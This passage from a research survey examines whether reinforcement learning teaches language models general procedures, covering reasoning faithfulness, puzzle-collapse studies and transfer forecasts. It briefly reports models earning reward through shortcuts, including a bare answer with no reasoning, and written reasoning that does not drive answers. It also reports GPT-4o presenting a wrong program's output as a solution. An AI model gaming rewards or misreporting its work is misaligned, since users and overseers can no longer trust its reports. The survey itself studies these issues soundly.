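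Several checks support the claim that the improvement came from the one-solution problems. Adding more functions with several solutions did not have the same effect, and the main pattern recurred with a different set of functions. When one-solution problems made up three quarters of the training set, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate than with the equal mix. It made more mistakes carrying out the method and sometimes gave fewer solutions than the problem required.

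The main results come from a single model, which Pang and Wang chose because it suited the question. They ruled out Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it reached only 27% on the basic test after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct because it reached 98% after just 20 updates. A stronger model might keep using derivation on the harder sets. The judge's errors are too few to explain a gap of 45 percentage points, but with only two labels, it can't identify answers that mix the strategies.

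The second model also averaged 39.8% on six mathematics test sets, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. Most of that gain comes from three small competition sets with 100 problems in total. The second model solved 32 of these problems, and the untrained model solved 23.

### Counting bits per token

Pang and Wang explain the effect of the one-solution problems in terms of information. If *N* candidate inputs are possible and *S* of them are correct, finding a correct one requires

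$$D = \log_2 \frac{N}{S}$$

bits of information, where one bit halves the number of candidates. A strategy that supplies more bits per token can solve harder problems within the same token limit.

Suppose a function adds each digit to the next and keeps only the last digit of each sum, so that 2591 becomes 740. To find an input for 740, the model has to search 10,000 four-digit strings. Ten of them work, one for each possible first digit, so *D* is log₂(10,000/10), or about 10 bits.

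A model that uses derivation can choose 2 as the first digit, and then the second digit must be 5, the third 9 and the fourth 1. Each of these three steps reduces ten options to one, which gives about 3.3 bits of information. If the model uses enumeration, a wrong guess rules out one string in 10,000, which gives about 0.00014 bits, and the model needs about 900 guesses on average. For a ten-digit input, derivation takes nine steps, while enumeration takes about 900 million guesses.

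Pang and Wang also prove that, with large groups of answers, the average GRPO update credits each token according to how much it raises the model's chance of reaching the right answer. A derivation step raises that chance much more than a typical guess, which barely changes it. But when a short problem has many solutions, guessing works fairly often and also gets rewarded. When there is only one solution, guessing almost never works, so the reward favours derivation more clearly. A shorter token limit and a ban on certain digits in the solution also made guessing less effective, and both led the model to use derivation more.

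This explains which strategy training rewards, but not why a model that usually derives its answers to familiar problems would stop doing so on longer ones, where guessing is even less useful. Training never rewarded the model on longer problems, so it may not have determined which strategy the model uses on them.

### Reading the strategy from internal states

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something about a model's output from the activity inside its network. Pang and Wang trained probes to predict whether an answer to a harder problem would use derivation or enumeration. For the first model, the probe did better than its baseline before the model had written any reasoning. For the second, it did so only after the model had written out its analysis of the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model may start a hard problem with its strategy already chosen,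 while the second takes the problem into account.

The model uses enumeration more for some functions than for others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the function. To control for this, they compared each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among problems with the same function and test set. That baseline can score as high as 76%, where guessing would score 50%.

But the model reads the whole problem, including the function's code, before it starts to write, so the early signal may reflect details of the particular problem rather than a fixed habit. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information it detects. To test that, researchers would have to alter the internal state and see whether the strategy changes.

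*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks a model's internal states during training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training on easy problems mainly strengthened features associated with direct answers and basic calculation. Training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened features associated with both calculation and multi-step reasoning. This helps describe how training changes a model, but a feature associated with multi-step reasoning can be just as active when the reasoning is wrong.

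In another experiment from the same paper, a model trained on one problem at a time. When the problem was hard, the model sometimes reached a high reward only after drifting much further from its starting point than it did on easier problems, and its accuracy on other problems could fall below the base model's. One rewarded answer to a geometry problem was just the number 40, with no reasoning, so a high reward on a hard problem can come from a shortcut.

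### Whether the written reasoning matters

Sorting answers by strategy assumes that the written reasoning leads to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning off early and making the model answer at once. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first *k* tokens of reasoning, and *p*_T the probability after all *T* tokens. The *causal importance* of the reasoning is the average difference between them:

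$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ and ranges from 0 to 1 in bits. If the model gives its answer a probability of 10% during the first half of the reasoning and 90% during the second half, the causal importance is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% from the start, the causal importance is zero.

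They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell during training on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On 17 kinds of puzzle, the reasoning became less sufficient for another model to work out the answer from it alone. Both measures rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

A low causal importance score can be misleading. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, the score can't exceed 0.1, even if the first tenth was essential. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained models to answer without any reasoning, which is a more convincing control than the score alone. On puzzles where both measures were low, the final accuracy of the two kinds of model differed by only about five points on average. On the other puzzles, the models that reasoned were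 18 points more accurate.

A low score implies different things about the method on different puzzles. One low-scoring puzzle is to count the 1s in a binary number. A network with a fixed number of layers can in principle do this in one step for numbers of any length, so an immediate answer could come from a general procedure. But a general procedure for the two-chain task almost certainly needs written steps, so for tasks like that, cutting off the reasoning can rule out a general procedure.

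A high score is much less informative, because a model without a general procedure can also depend heavily on what it has written. Examples are a model that lists guesses until one works and a model that multiplies with a faulty rule for large columns.

Yu and colleagues also found ways to make the model depend more on its written reasoning. On eight puzzles with very low scores, they first had the model imitate worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and larger sets of solutions generally raised accuracy too. Adding causal importance to the reward also increased it but left accuracy about the same. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy but depend on their written reasoning to very different degrees.

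### Changing the test problems

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether ordinary tests on unseen problems are still informative. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on the MATH test problems after reinforcement learning on the training problems, and 74.4% when it was instead trained on the test problems themselves. With supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, it scored 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training problems and 64.2% after training on the test problems.

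They conclude that success on unseen problems no longer measures generalisation after reinforcement learning. But the equal scores don't show that the model learned heuristics. The scores would also be equal if training taught a method that works equally well on both sets, or if it made existing methods more reliable. The untrained model already scored 68.8%, so there was little gain to explain in either case.

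They also divided the problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. They report that models trained on harder levels did better on the levels they had not trained on. The 7-billion-parameter models' average scores on the other four levels show this trend, but the untrained model's scores on the same levels largely explain it.

| Trained on | Trained model, other four levels | Untrained model, same four levels |
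|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Level 2 | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| Level 3 | 78.9% | 77.3% |
| Level 4 | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 84.1% | 83.4% |

The average rises mainly because each row leaves out the level used for training, so the model trained on the hardest level takes an easier test. That model improved the least over the untrained model. In a further experiment, every model took the same balanced test, and those trained on harder problems scored higher. But Chen and colleagues picked the version of each model that scored best on that test.

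In another test, they trained a model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five sets whose content was less and less similar to those problems. It beat the untrained model by 17.5 points on the most similar set and by less than one point on the next, and it was 2.5 points behind on the least similar. Each set has only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point deficit is only two problems. The rapid loss of the initial gain is more meaningful, but part of it comes from the untrained model, which scored only 29% on the most similar set and 43–48% on the others. The trained model scored about 45% on all five.

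The most striking result came from changing a rule. A problem might state that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on changed ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model reciting knowledge instead of reasoning. The drop shows that the model often fails to apply stated rules. But a pocket calculator with a fixed order of operations would fail in the same way, even though its procedure for ordinary arithmetic is general. Changed problems test whether a model can adapt a method, not whether the method is general. The untrained model's score on the changed problems would also be needed to tell whether reinforcement learning contributed to the drop.

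### How quickly the reward levels off

Training already produces a learning curve, so no extra experiment is needed to get one. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at learning curves for signs that a model was learning something useful beyond its training problems. They trained models on as few as eight problems and recorded when the training reward *saturated*, meaning it first reached 99% of its maximum. The table shows the results for eight mathematics problems. Gains are measured up to saturation and given in percentage points.

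| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH500 | Gain on AMC (mathematics) | Gain on SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model mastered the training problems soonest and improved least on the tests. Rahman and colleagues argue that it memorised the answers. According to a judge model, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. When the researchers replaced part of a larger answer key with wrong answers, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast as with the correct key, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain its small improvement on the tests.

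They then tried to correct this in a Llama base model by continuing its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and training it to imitate about 43,500 solutions with full reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the new model saturated later and improved on the tests, even when it trained on only eight problems or when many of the reference answers were wrong. Imitating only the final solutions to the same problems mostly didn't help. How quickly a model saturates therefore depends strongly on what it learned before reinforcement learning.

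Slow saturation is limited evidence of a general procedure. The evidence comes from two model families, and the ordinary Qwen model saturated much earlier than the mathematical one but gained slightly more on MATH500. The tests also measured benchmark scores, not success on larger versions of the same problem. More importantly, a gain of 30 points from only eight problems must come mostly from abilities the model already had, so slow saturation may simply mean that those abilities needed a lot of sharpening.

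Reward can also rise steeply when a model learns something new, so a steep rise is not always a sign of memorisation. In the DELTA experiment, success rose sharply after a long plateau, and the model could then solve new problems of the same family.

### Heuristics that add up to a procedure

All of these tests treat general procedures and heuristics as alternatives, but a network could contain many small heuristics that work far beyond the training range when combined. One example is decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decodes shifts of 13 unusually well, presumably because they are by far the most common in its training data. It also decodes small shifts better than large ones, which could mean that it carries out a general procedure step by step, with some chance of error at each step. But it could also have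 learned 26 separate facts, such as that *b* goes back to *a*, and be able to chain them only a few times.

Long multiplication consists of a table of single-digit products, rules for adding and carrying, and an instruction to continue until no digits are left. A pupil can memorise the table, which covers only a hundred cases. The instruction to continue makes the method general. Finding heuristics inside a model therefore doesn't show that its overall method is a heuristic.

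On this view, a general procedure and a set of heuristics differ only in degree. A method might fail one step beyond the training range, a thousand steps beyond it, or not at all. That seems right, but the tests are still useful because they can measure how far the parts combine and whether the model uses them when it should. Ni and colleagues' small models could apply an operation once or twice but not three times. Pang and Wang's first model had a method for working backwards but often didn't use it on longer problems. For practical purposes, heuristics that together multiplied numbers correctly up to a million digits would be as good as a general procedure. But if they stopped working just past the training range, they would give little reason to expect that reinforcement learning can find general methods for harder problems.

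### The most telling combination of tests

A convincing experiment would apply several of these tests to the same task, because each leaves different explanations open. The task should have a known procedure, an adjustable size and a program that can check every step. An invented task, like the programming language in DELTA, would be better than multiplication, which textbooks explain. The experiment could go as follows:

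1. Train the model up to a fixed size and test it on larger problems, with enough room to write out the longer solutions. Include problems for which likely shortcuts give a different answer from the procedure. To catch the faulty multiplication rule, for example, an experimenter could deliberately pick pairs with large column totals.
2. Record the strategy and check the individual steps at each size. If the strategy stays the same and accuracy falls gradually, small errors that build up over long solutions may be the cause. If the strategy changes, as it did for Pang and Wang's first model, the model's choice of method depends on the range.
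3. Change one intermediate result in the model's written work and let it continue. A model that follows its own steps should reach the particular wrong answer that the change implies, unless it notices the error and says so. If it silently gives the original answer, it probably didn't get that answer from the written steps.
4. Run the same tests on the base model and at several points during training, and repeat everything with another model family.

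The third test is particularly useful because it predicts a specific wrong answer, which a model is very unlikely to give by luck. Passing the first three tests would be good evidence that the model follows a general procedure, at least up to the largest size tested. The comparison with the base model is still needed to show whether the procedure came from reinforcement learning.

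## What failure on larger problems shows

A model that fails on larger problems may have learned only heuristics, or it may be making occasional mistakes while following a general procedure. Much of the debate over which explanation is right has focused on one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi.

### How small errors add up

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves. If a model follows the right procedure and gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finishing without a mistake is

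$$P = p^{\,2^N - 1}$$

| Disks | Moves | Finishes at 99.9% per move | Finishes at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. Squaring barely changes a chance close to 1 but quickly shrinks a lower one, so accuracy holds up for a while and then collapses, even though the method is the same at every size. Making the model's errors ten times rarer delays the collapse by only about three disks.

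A steep fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model has the right method. The details of how it fails matter more than the shape of the accuracy curve.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand in a line with one empty space between the colours. They have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
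- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared "thinking" models, which write a long chain of thought, with versions that don't. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens and had 25 attempts at each problem size, and a simulator checked every move. These models are now out of date, so the scores describe what was possible in early 2025.

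On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the thinking ones or better, and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. The reasoning got longer as the puzzles got larger, but it began to shrink near the size where accuracy collapsed, most clearly in OpenAI's o3-mini, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits.

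The medium-sized puzzles are also relevant to the dispute about sharpening. When the ordinary and thinking models could spend the same total number of tokens, they did about equally well on MATH500, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest. But the thinking models did better on the medium-sized puzzles, an advantage that a comparison based only on MATH500 would have missed.

Shojaee and colleagues then added an algorithm for solving the puzzle to the prompt. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding a solution, and that their training had not given them problem-solving skills that generalise past a certain complexity.

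### Running out of room

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the models' token limit was too small for the answers. At about eight tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes more than 65,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit even without any reasoning.

The Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks is too long for the models to write out, but the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,000 tokens, and the models were already failing there. A later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops the puzzles with more than 12 disks and adds that the first wrong move usually comes early. It came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks, and at around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten. Running out of room could cut an answer short, but it wouldn't by itself produce an illegal move so early.

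### Slips that accumulate

Khan and colleagues also pointed out that the Apple study never compared its results with the error-accumulation formula. The formula predicts the early mistakes. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong makes its first mistake by move 69 half the time, however long the puzzle is.

The Apple researchers replied with an experiment at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. R1 still collapsed at eight disks, while with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine. So random sampling isn't the main cause of the collapse, but a model can still make mistakes without it, whenever its most likely token is wrong. There is only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size, so at temperature zero the model should give much the same answer on every attempt, and a single mistake would reduce its score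 to zero.

R1's score with ordinary sampling fits the formula fairly well. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, the formula predicts a success rate of 3% with nine disks, or about one success in 25 attempts at best, and 43% with seven. In the study, models solved more than half of the puzzles of roughly the seven-disk length, so the success rate probably fell a little more steeply than the formula predicts.

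Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the assumption of independent errors fits the data poorly. They used about 200,000 prompts to test R1 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on eight long, repetitive tasks, including addition, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi. In their theory, small errors in the attention mechanism accumulate over the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The errors are related because the model keeps processing similar tokens in the same slightly wrong way.

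Their formula for accuracy has two parameters. One, *r*, is a noise rate, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

$$P = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Related errors therefore produce a longer stretch of near-perfect scores and a sharper drop after it, which looks even more like a sudden loss of the ability to reason.

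The formula fitted most of the tasks well, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm, but it failed completely on one. A good fit shows that one steady source of error is enough to produce a sudden drop in accuracy. It doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, because other mechanisms could produce a curve of the same shape.

### The eleven-move puzzle

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with a boat that holds *k* people is solvable only if *k* is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2*k* − 1. The Apple study used a three-person boat for its larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs were impossible, and the models got zero for not solving them.

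The Apple researchers removed those puzzles, but replied that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. This is their best evidence, because a model with R1's estimated accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi, 99.3% per move, would get through 11 moves 93% of the time, but the models' solutions typically broke a rule at around the fourth move. Checker Jumping provides similar evidence, since the models' performance collapsed at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves.

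Slips in carrying out a known method can't easily explain the failures on River Crossing. The Apple researchers suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few worked solutions. If they are right, the models had a workable method for the Tower of Hanoi but not for River Crossing because of their training data. River Crossing has a much shorter solution, so failure on it is better evidence of a missing procedure than failure on the Tower of Hanoi, which got most of the attention.

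### Giving up early

The shrinking chains of thought suggest that a model may also fail because it stops trying when a problem looks too long. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on 21 kinds of logic puzzle, with five of each kind at each difficulty level. On Mosaic, GPT-5 wrote about 22,000 tokens per puzzle at the normal level and solved four out of five. At the hard level, it wrote only about 9,000 and solved none. But on Keen, it wrote about 14,000 tokens per puzzle at the normal level and 40,000 at the hard level, where it again solved none. Giving up early can therefore explain only some of the failures.

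A model that stops early may still have learned the method. Pang and Wang's model had also learned a method, working backwards, but switched to guessing on longer problems. For someone who wants the answer, failing to use a method is no better than lacking it, but it may be much easier to fix with further training.

### Which algorithm the prompt contains

The most puzzling Apple result is that putting an algorithm in the prompt didn't help the models. *Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles* (2026) starts from the same uncertainty about whether models fail because they can't find an algorithm, can't carry one out, or face too many steps. It treats the puzzles as *reachability* problems, where every arrangement of the pieces is a point, every legal move links two points, and the task is to find a path from the start to the goal.

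The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks has 3^10, or 59,049, arrangements. A general search algorithm can find the path, but it has to keep a record of where it has been. The puzzle's regular structure also allows much simpler methods. One well-known method alternates between two kinds of move:

1. Move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the three pegs.
2. Make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

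The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. The player needs to remember only the current arrangement and whether to move the smallest disk or another one next. The method works for any number of disks.

*Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles* proves that small transformers can express some simple algorithms of this kind more easily than general search algorithms. In its experiments, hints describing simple algorithms substantially improved the models' accuracy and delayed its collapse until the puzzles were larger.

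The two studies tested different kinds of help, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Apple's. Apple's prompt for the Tower of Hanoi contained the recursive algorithm. To move ten disks, you move nine out of the way, move the largest, then move the nine back on top. Moving nine means first moving eight, and so on, so the model has to keep track of many unfinished instructions. R1 and Claude had very likely seen this algorithm many times already.

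The prescribed algorithm for Checker Jumping was a backtracking search, which tries every legal move and goes back when it gets stuck, with no rule for identifying the right move. The Apple researchers write that the model "only needs to execute the prescribed steps", but here those steps include the whole search. The experiment shows that the models couldn't carry out a long search in text, but not that they would have failed with a direct rule for choosing each move.

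### Carrying out one move at a time

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Checker Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi, so all the remaining errors were in carrying it out. They then split the work into separate calls. In each call, the model saw only the strategy and the current position, and returned one move and the new position.

On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong in at most 8% of its attempts at any step, and the errors were spread evenly across steps. With an 8% error rate, the model would almost certainly fail to complete the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks if it answered each step only once, but voting can correct these errors. If the model keeps answering each step until one answer is five votes ahead, the error rate per step falls to about one in 200,000, even if all the wrong votes agree. The model then finishes all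 4,095 moves about 98% of the time.

In Checker Jumping, nearly every step was easy, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those steps more likely. If the model gets a step wrong 60% of the time, it is right 40% of the time with a single vote, 23% if the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, and 12% if it needs a lead of five.

As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and then vote on those predictions. Seeing where a move leads can expose a mistake that isn't obvious at the time. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates over 50 runs at low reasoning effort.

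| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Random slips can't explain the middle columns, because they wouldn't make a longer puzzle easier than a shorter one. With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers, never the one with 15, and nearly always the one with 16. Some sizes probably contain a position that the model consistently misreads. Different models made mistakes at largely different positions, so the difficulty is not in the puzzle itself.

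A third possibility, besides random slips and a missing method, is that the model follows the right strategy almost everywhere but gets a particular kind of position wrong every time, like the imaginary multiplier that mishandles columns above 400. On many puzzle sizes, it would appear to have mastered the procedure.

### Newer models

The models in the Apple study failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 of each, but it had the strategy in its prompt and a program directing its calls, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It still reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution gets too long for a model to keep track of the disks. The formula suggests that any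 model with a nonzero error rate will collapse this way, so better models should move the collapse to longer solutions but not eliminate it.

Scores of zero on other puzzles have not lasted. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solved none of 200 extremely hard Sudoku puzzles and none of 200 hard mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the first 50 Sudoku puzzles and 26% of the first 50 mazes. In 14 of its 23 Sudoku failures, it hit the token limit without giving an answer, and in only three did its answer break a row, column or box rule. An accuracy score alone would not distinguish between these failures.

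### Larger, combined and new kinds of problem

None of these puzzle studies trained a model, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from everything else the developers did. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the training themselves in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 templates, programs that each generate one type of mathematics problem at a chosen difficulty and calculate the answers. The templates cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. One generates problems about finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, which get harder as the answer gets longer.

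*OMEGA* first tested four existing models, including R1 and o4-mini. Their accuracy fell from nearly perfect at the easiest levels to nearly zero at the hardest. Dziri (2025), summarizing the paper, writes that two or three extra steps could cut accuracy from 80% to almost zero, and infers that the models had learned patterns for particular levels rather than the full algorithms.

If the extra steps were like the earlier ones, she would have a good case. A model that solves five-step problems 80% of the time gets each step right about 96% of the time and should solve 70% of eight-step problems. But one level can add a lot of work. For example, one task is to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular polygon. An octagon has 20 diagonals and a twelve-sided polygon has 54, so the same method requires much more counting. Models also failed for other reasons. In about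 38% of R1's wrong responses, the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it, and models sometimes avoided tedious calculations.

Sun, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems at a time. They tested three kinds of generalisation.

*Exploratory* generalisation means solving harder problems from the same template. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points at those levels and 19 on harder problems. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% on harder ones. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels and 8 on harder problems. Sometimes accuracy at the top level did not improve. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, it stayed at 3% whether the model had trained on levels 1 and 2 or on levels 1 to 4.

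The model probably had a method for finding greatest common divisors. Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller, works for numbers of every size and appears in many textbooks. The failures on larger problems seem more likely to come from mistakes in dividing long numbers, but the exploratory scores cover only final answers, so they can't confirm this.

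*Compositional* generalisation means combining two skills that the model trained on separately. Training improved the separate skills, but accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by less than six points. In the string experiments, reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine functions, but that model had trained on pairs of functions, while the *OMEGA* model had not trained on any combined problems. *OMEGA* also deliberately left out problems that could be solved by applying one skill after the other.

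Some of the separate skills were also still weak. Accuracy on rotated polygons rose from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on matching letter patterns rose only from 6% to 16%. Even if combining the two took no extra skill, a model with those success rates would solve about 11% of the combined problems.

*Transformative* generalisation means dropping a familiar method for a new one. In one setting, the model trained on polynomial equations that it could solve by testing a list of possible fractions. The test included equations such as

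$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

which has no solution of that kind. The trick is to substitute *x* = *t* − 2/*t*, after which most of the terms cancel and leave a quadratic equation in *t*⁵. The real solution is 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196.

Accuracy on these tests was often 0% after training. The only clear gain was ten percentage points, on easy variants where the usual method still worked. On matrix problems, the base model already solved 70% of the transformative test. Training lowered that score by 30 points while raising accuracy on the familiar problems by 56, apparently because rewarding the usual method led the model to use it where it didn't fit.

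These results show that practice with a familiar method doesn't produce a new one. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could find the new method, because no training problem rewarded using it. In DELTA, the training problems did require an unfamiliar solution, and the model eventually found one with the help of partial credit.

### Reading the errors

The pattern of errors often shows whether a model lacks a procedure or carries one out badly.

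| What to look at | Slips in a sound method | A wrong or missing method |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | At about the same move on average, whatever the size | After a few moves, or always at the same kind of position |
| Accuracy as size grows | Falls smoothly with the number of steps | Drops suddenly, or goes down and up again |
| Repeated attempts at one step | Mostly right, so voting helps | The same wrong answer keeps winning |
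| A simple, explicit rule in the prompt | Helps little if the model already used it | Can help a lot |
| Strategy in the chain of thought | Stays the same | Changes to guessing, or there never was one |

The Tower of Hanoi results mostly belong in the middle column. One exception is that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. In single attempts, that could be luck. If it holds on average, the error rate per move must rise with the number of disks, perhaps because there is more to keep track of. River Crossing belongs in the right-hand column. GPT-5.2's trouble with Checker Jumping falls between these two columns, because its strategy was sound but its mistakes were systematic.

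### What tools change

A model that can write and run a program doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. Pushkin and Abbé cite Lawsen's finding that the models from the Apple study could write a correct program for a puzzle they couldn't solve move by move. A program that works for any number of disks is an explicit general procedure, and anyone can test it at sizes far beyond what the model could write out.

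Khan and colleagues tested models on River Crossing puzzles with and without tools. Without tools, o4-mini failed on puzzles such as five pairs with a boat that holds three, and sometimes declared them logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved puzzles with two to five pairs, typically by writing a program to search all possible positions.

With 20 pairs and a boat for four, that search would take too long, so the models needed a better method. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but wrong rule and presented the result as a solution. O4-mini also began with a wrong rule, but it simulated the crossing, detected the failure and switched to a method that keeps each actor with their agent. In an easy solution of this kind, two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across after 37 crossings. So the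 puzzle with 20 pairs is, in a sense, simpler than the one with three pairs and a boat for two. The comparison covers only a few conversations, but it shows that a model with tools to carry out the steps still has to find a method.

The Apple researchers deliberately excluded tools. They argue that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one would reveal little about reasoning, and they compare the models to students who have to integrate by hand in an exam. That is a fair reason to exclude tools when measuring how reliably a model works through steps. Tools are useful for testing whether reinforcement learning can discover procedures, because they remove most execution errors, but the test needs a puzzle whose solution isn't already in textbooks.

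## Whether the gains carry over to other forms and subjects

A model could follow a procedure correctly at every problem size and still fail when the form or subject changes. The smallest change is to present the same problem differently, such as in a story instead of a diagram. A larger change is a new subject where a program can still check the answers, such as programming for a model trained on mathematics. The largest is to tasks like giving advice, where no program can check the answer.

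### Two forecasts from early 2025

The researcher Nathan Lambert predicted wide transfer in *Why reasoning models will generalize*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. Language models store information in their weights and produce text one token at a time. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model spend more computation on the parts of an answer that need it and refer back to partial results. None of this is specific to mathematics, so training that makes a model better at using a chain of thought should help in many subjects. Lambert also describes the skill as learning to spend more effort on harder problems.

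As early evidence, he pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 ranked highly for creative writing and humour, and that OpenAI's models had learned to apply safety rules in unfamiliar situations. Neither example isolates the effect of practice on checkable problems, because DeepSeek also trained R1 on writing and other general tasks, and OpenAI had a model judge answers against the safety rules during training.

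Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, expected narrower gains. Reinforcement learning requires judging a huge number of attempts, so it works best when attempts are easy to check. It also needs pretraining data with plenty of relevant information. Epoch AI calls tasks that meet both conditions "pure reasoning tasks". Mathematical proof is an ideal case, while video editing is a poor one because little text records what makes an edit good and judging each attempt is slow. Epoch AI put the odds at about 3 in 5 that an AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems by the end of 2027, but expected agents that reliably operate ordinary software to come much later.

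The forecasts overlap more than they seem to. Lambert also expected the best results in mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI thought legal writing and financial modelling could improve because a good judge can recognise good work in those fields. They differ on whether practice with easily checked problems helps with everything else. Researchers can test this by training a model on one kind of problem and evaluating it on another.

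### The same problem in three forms

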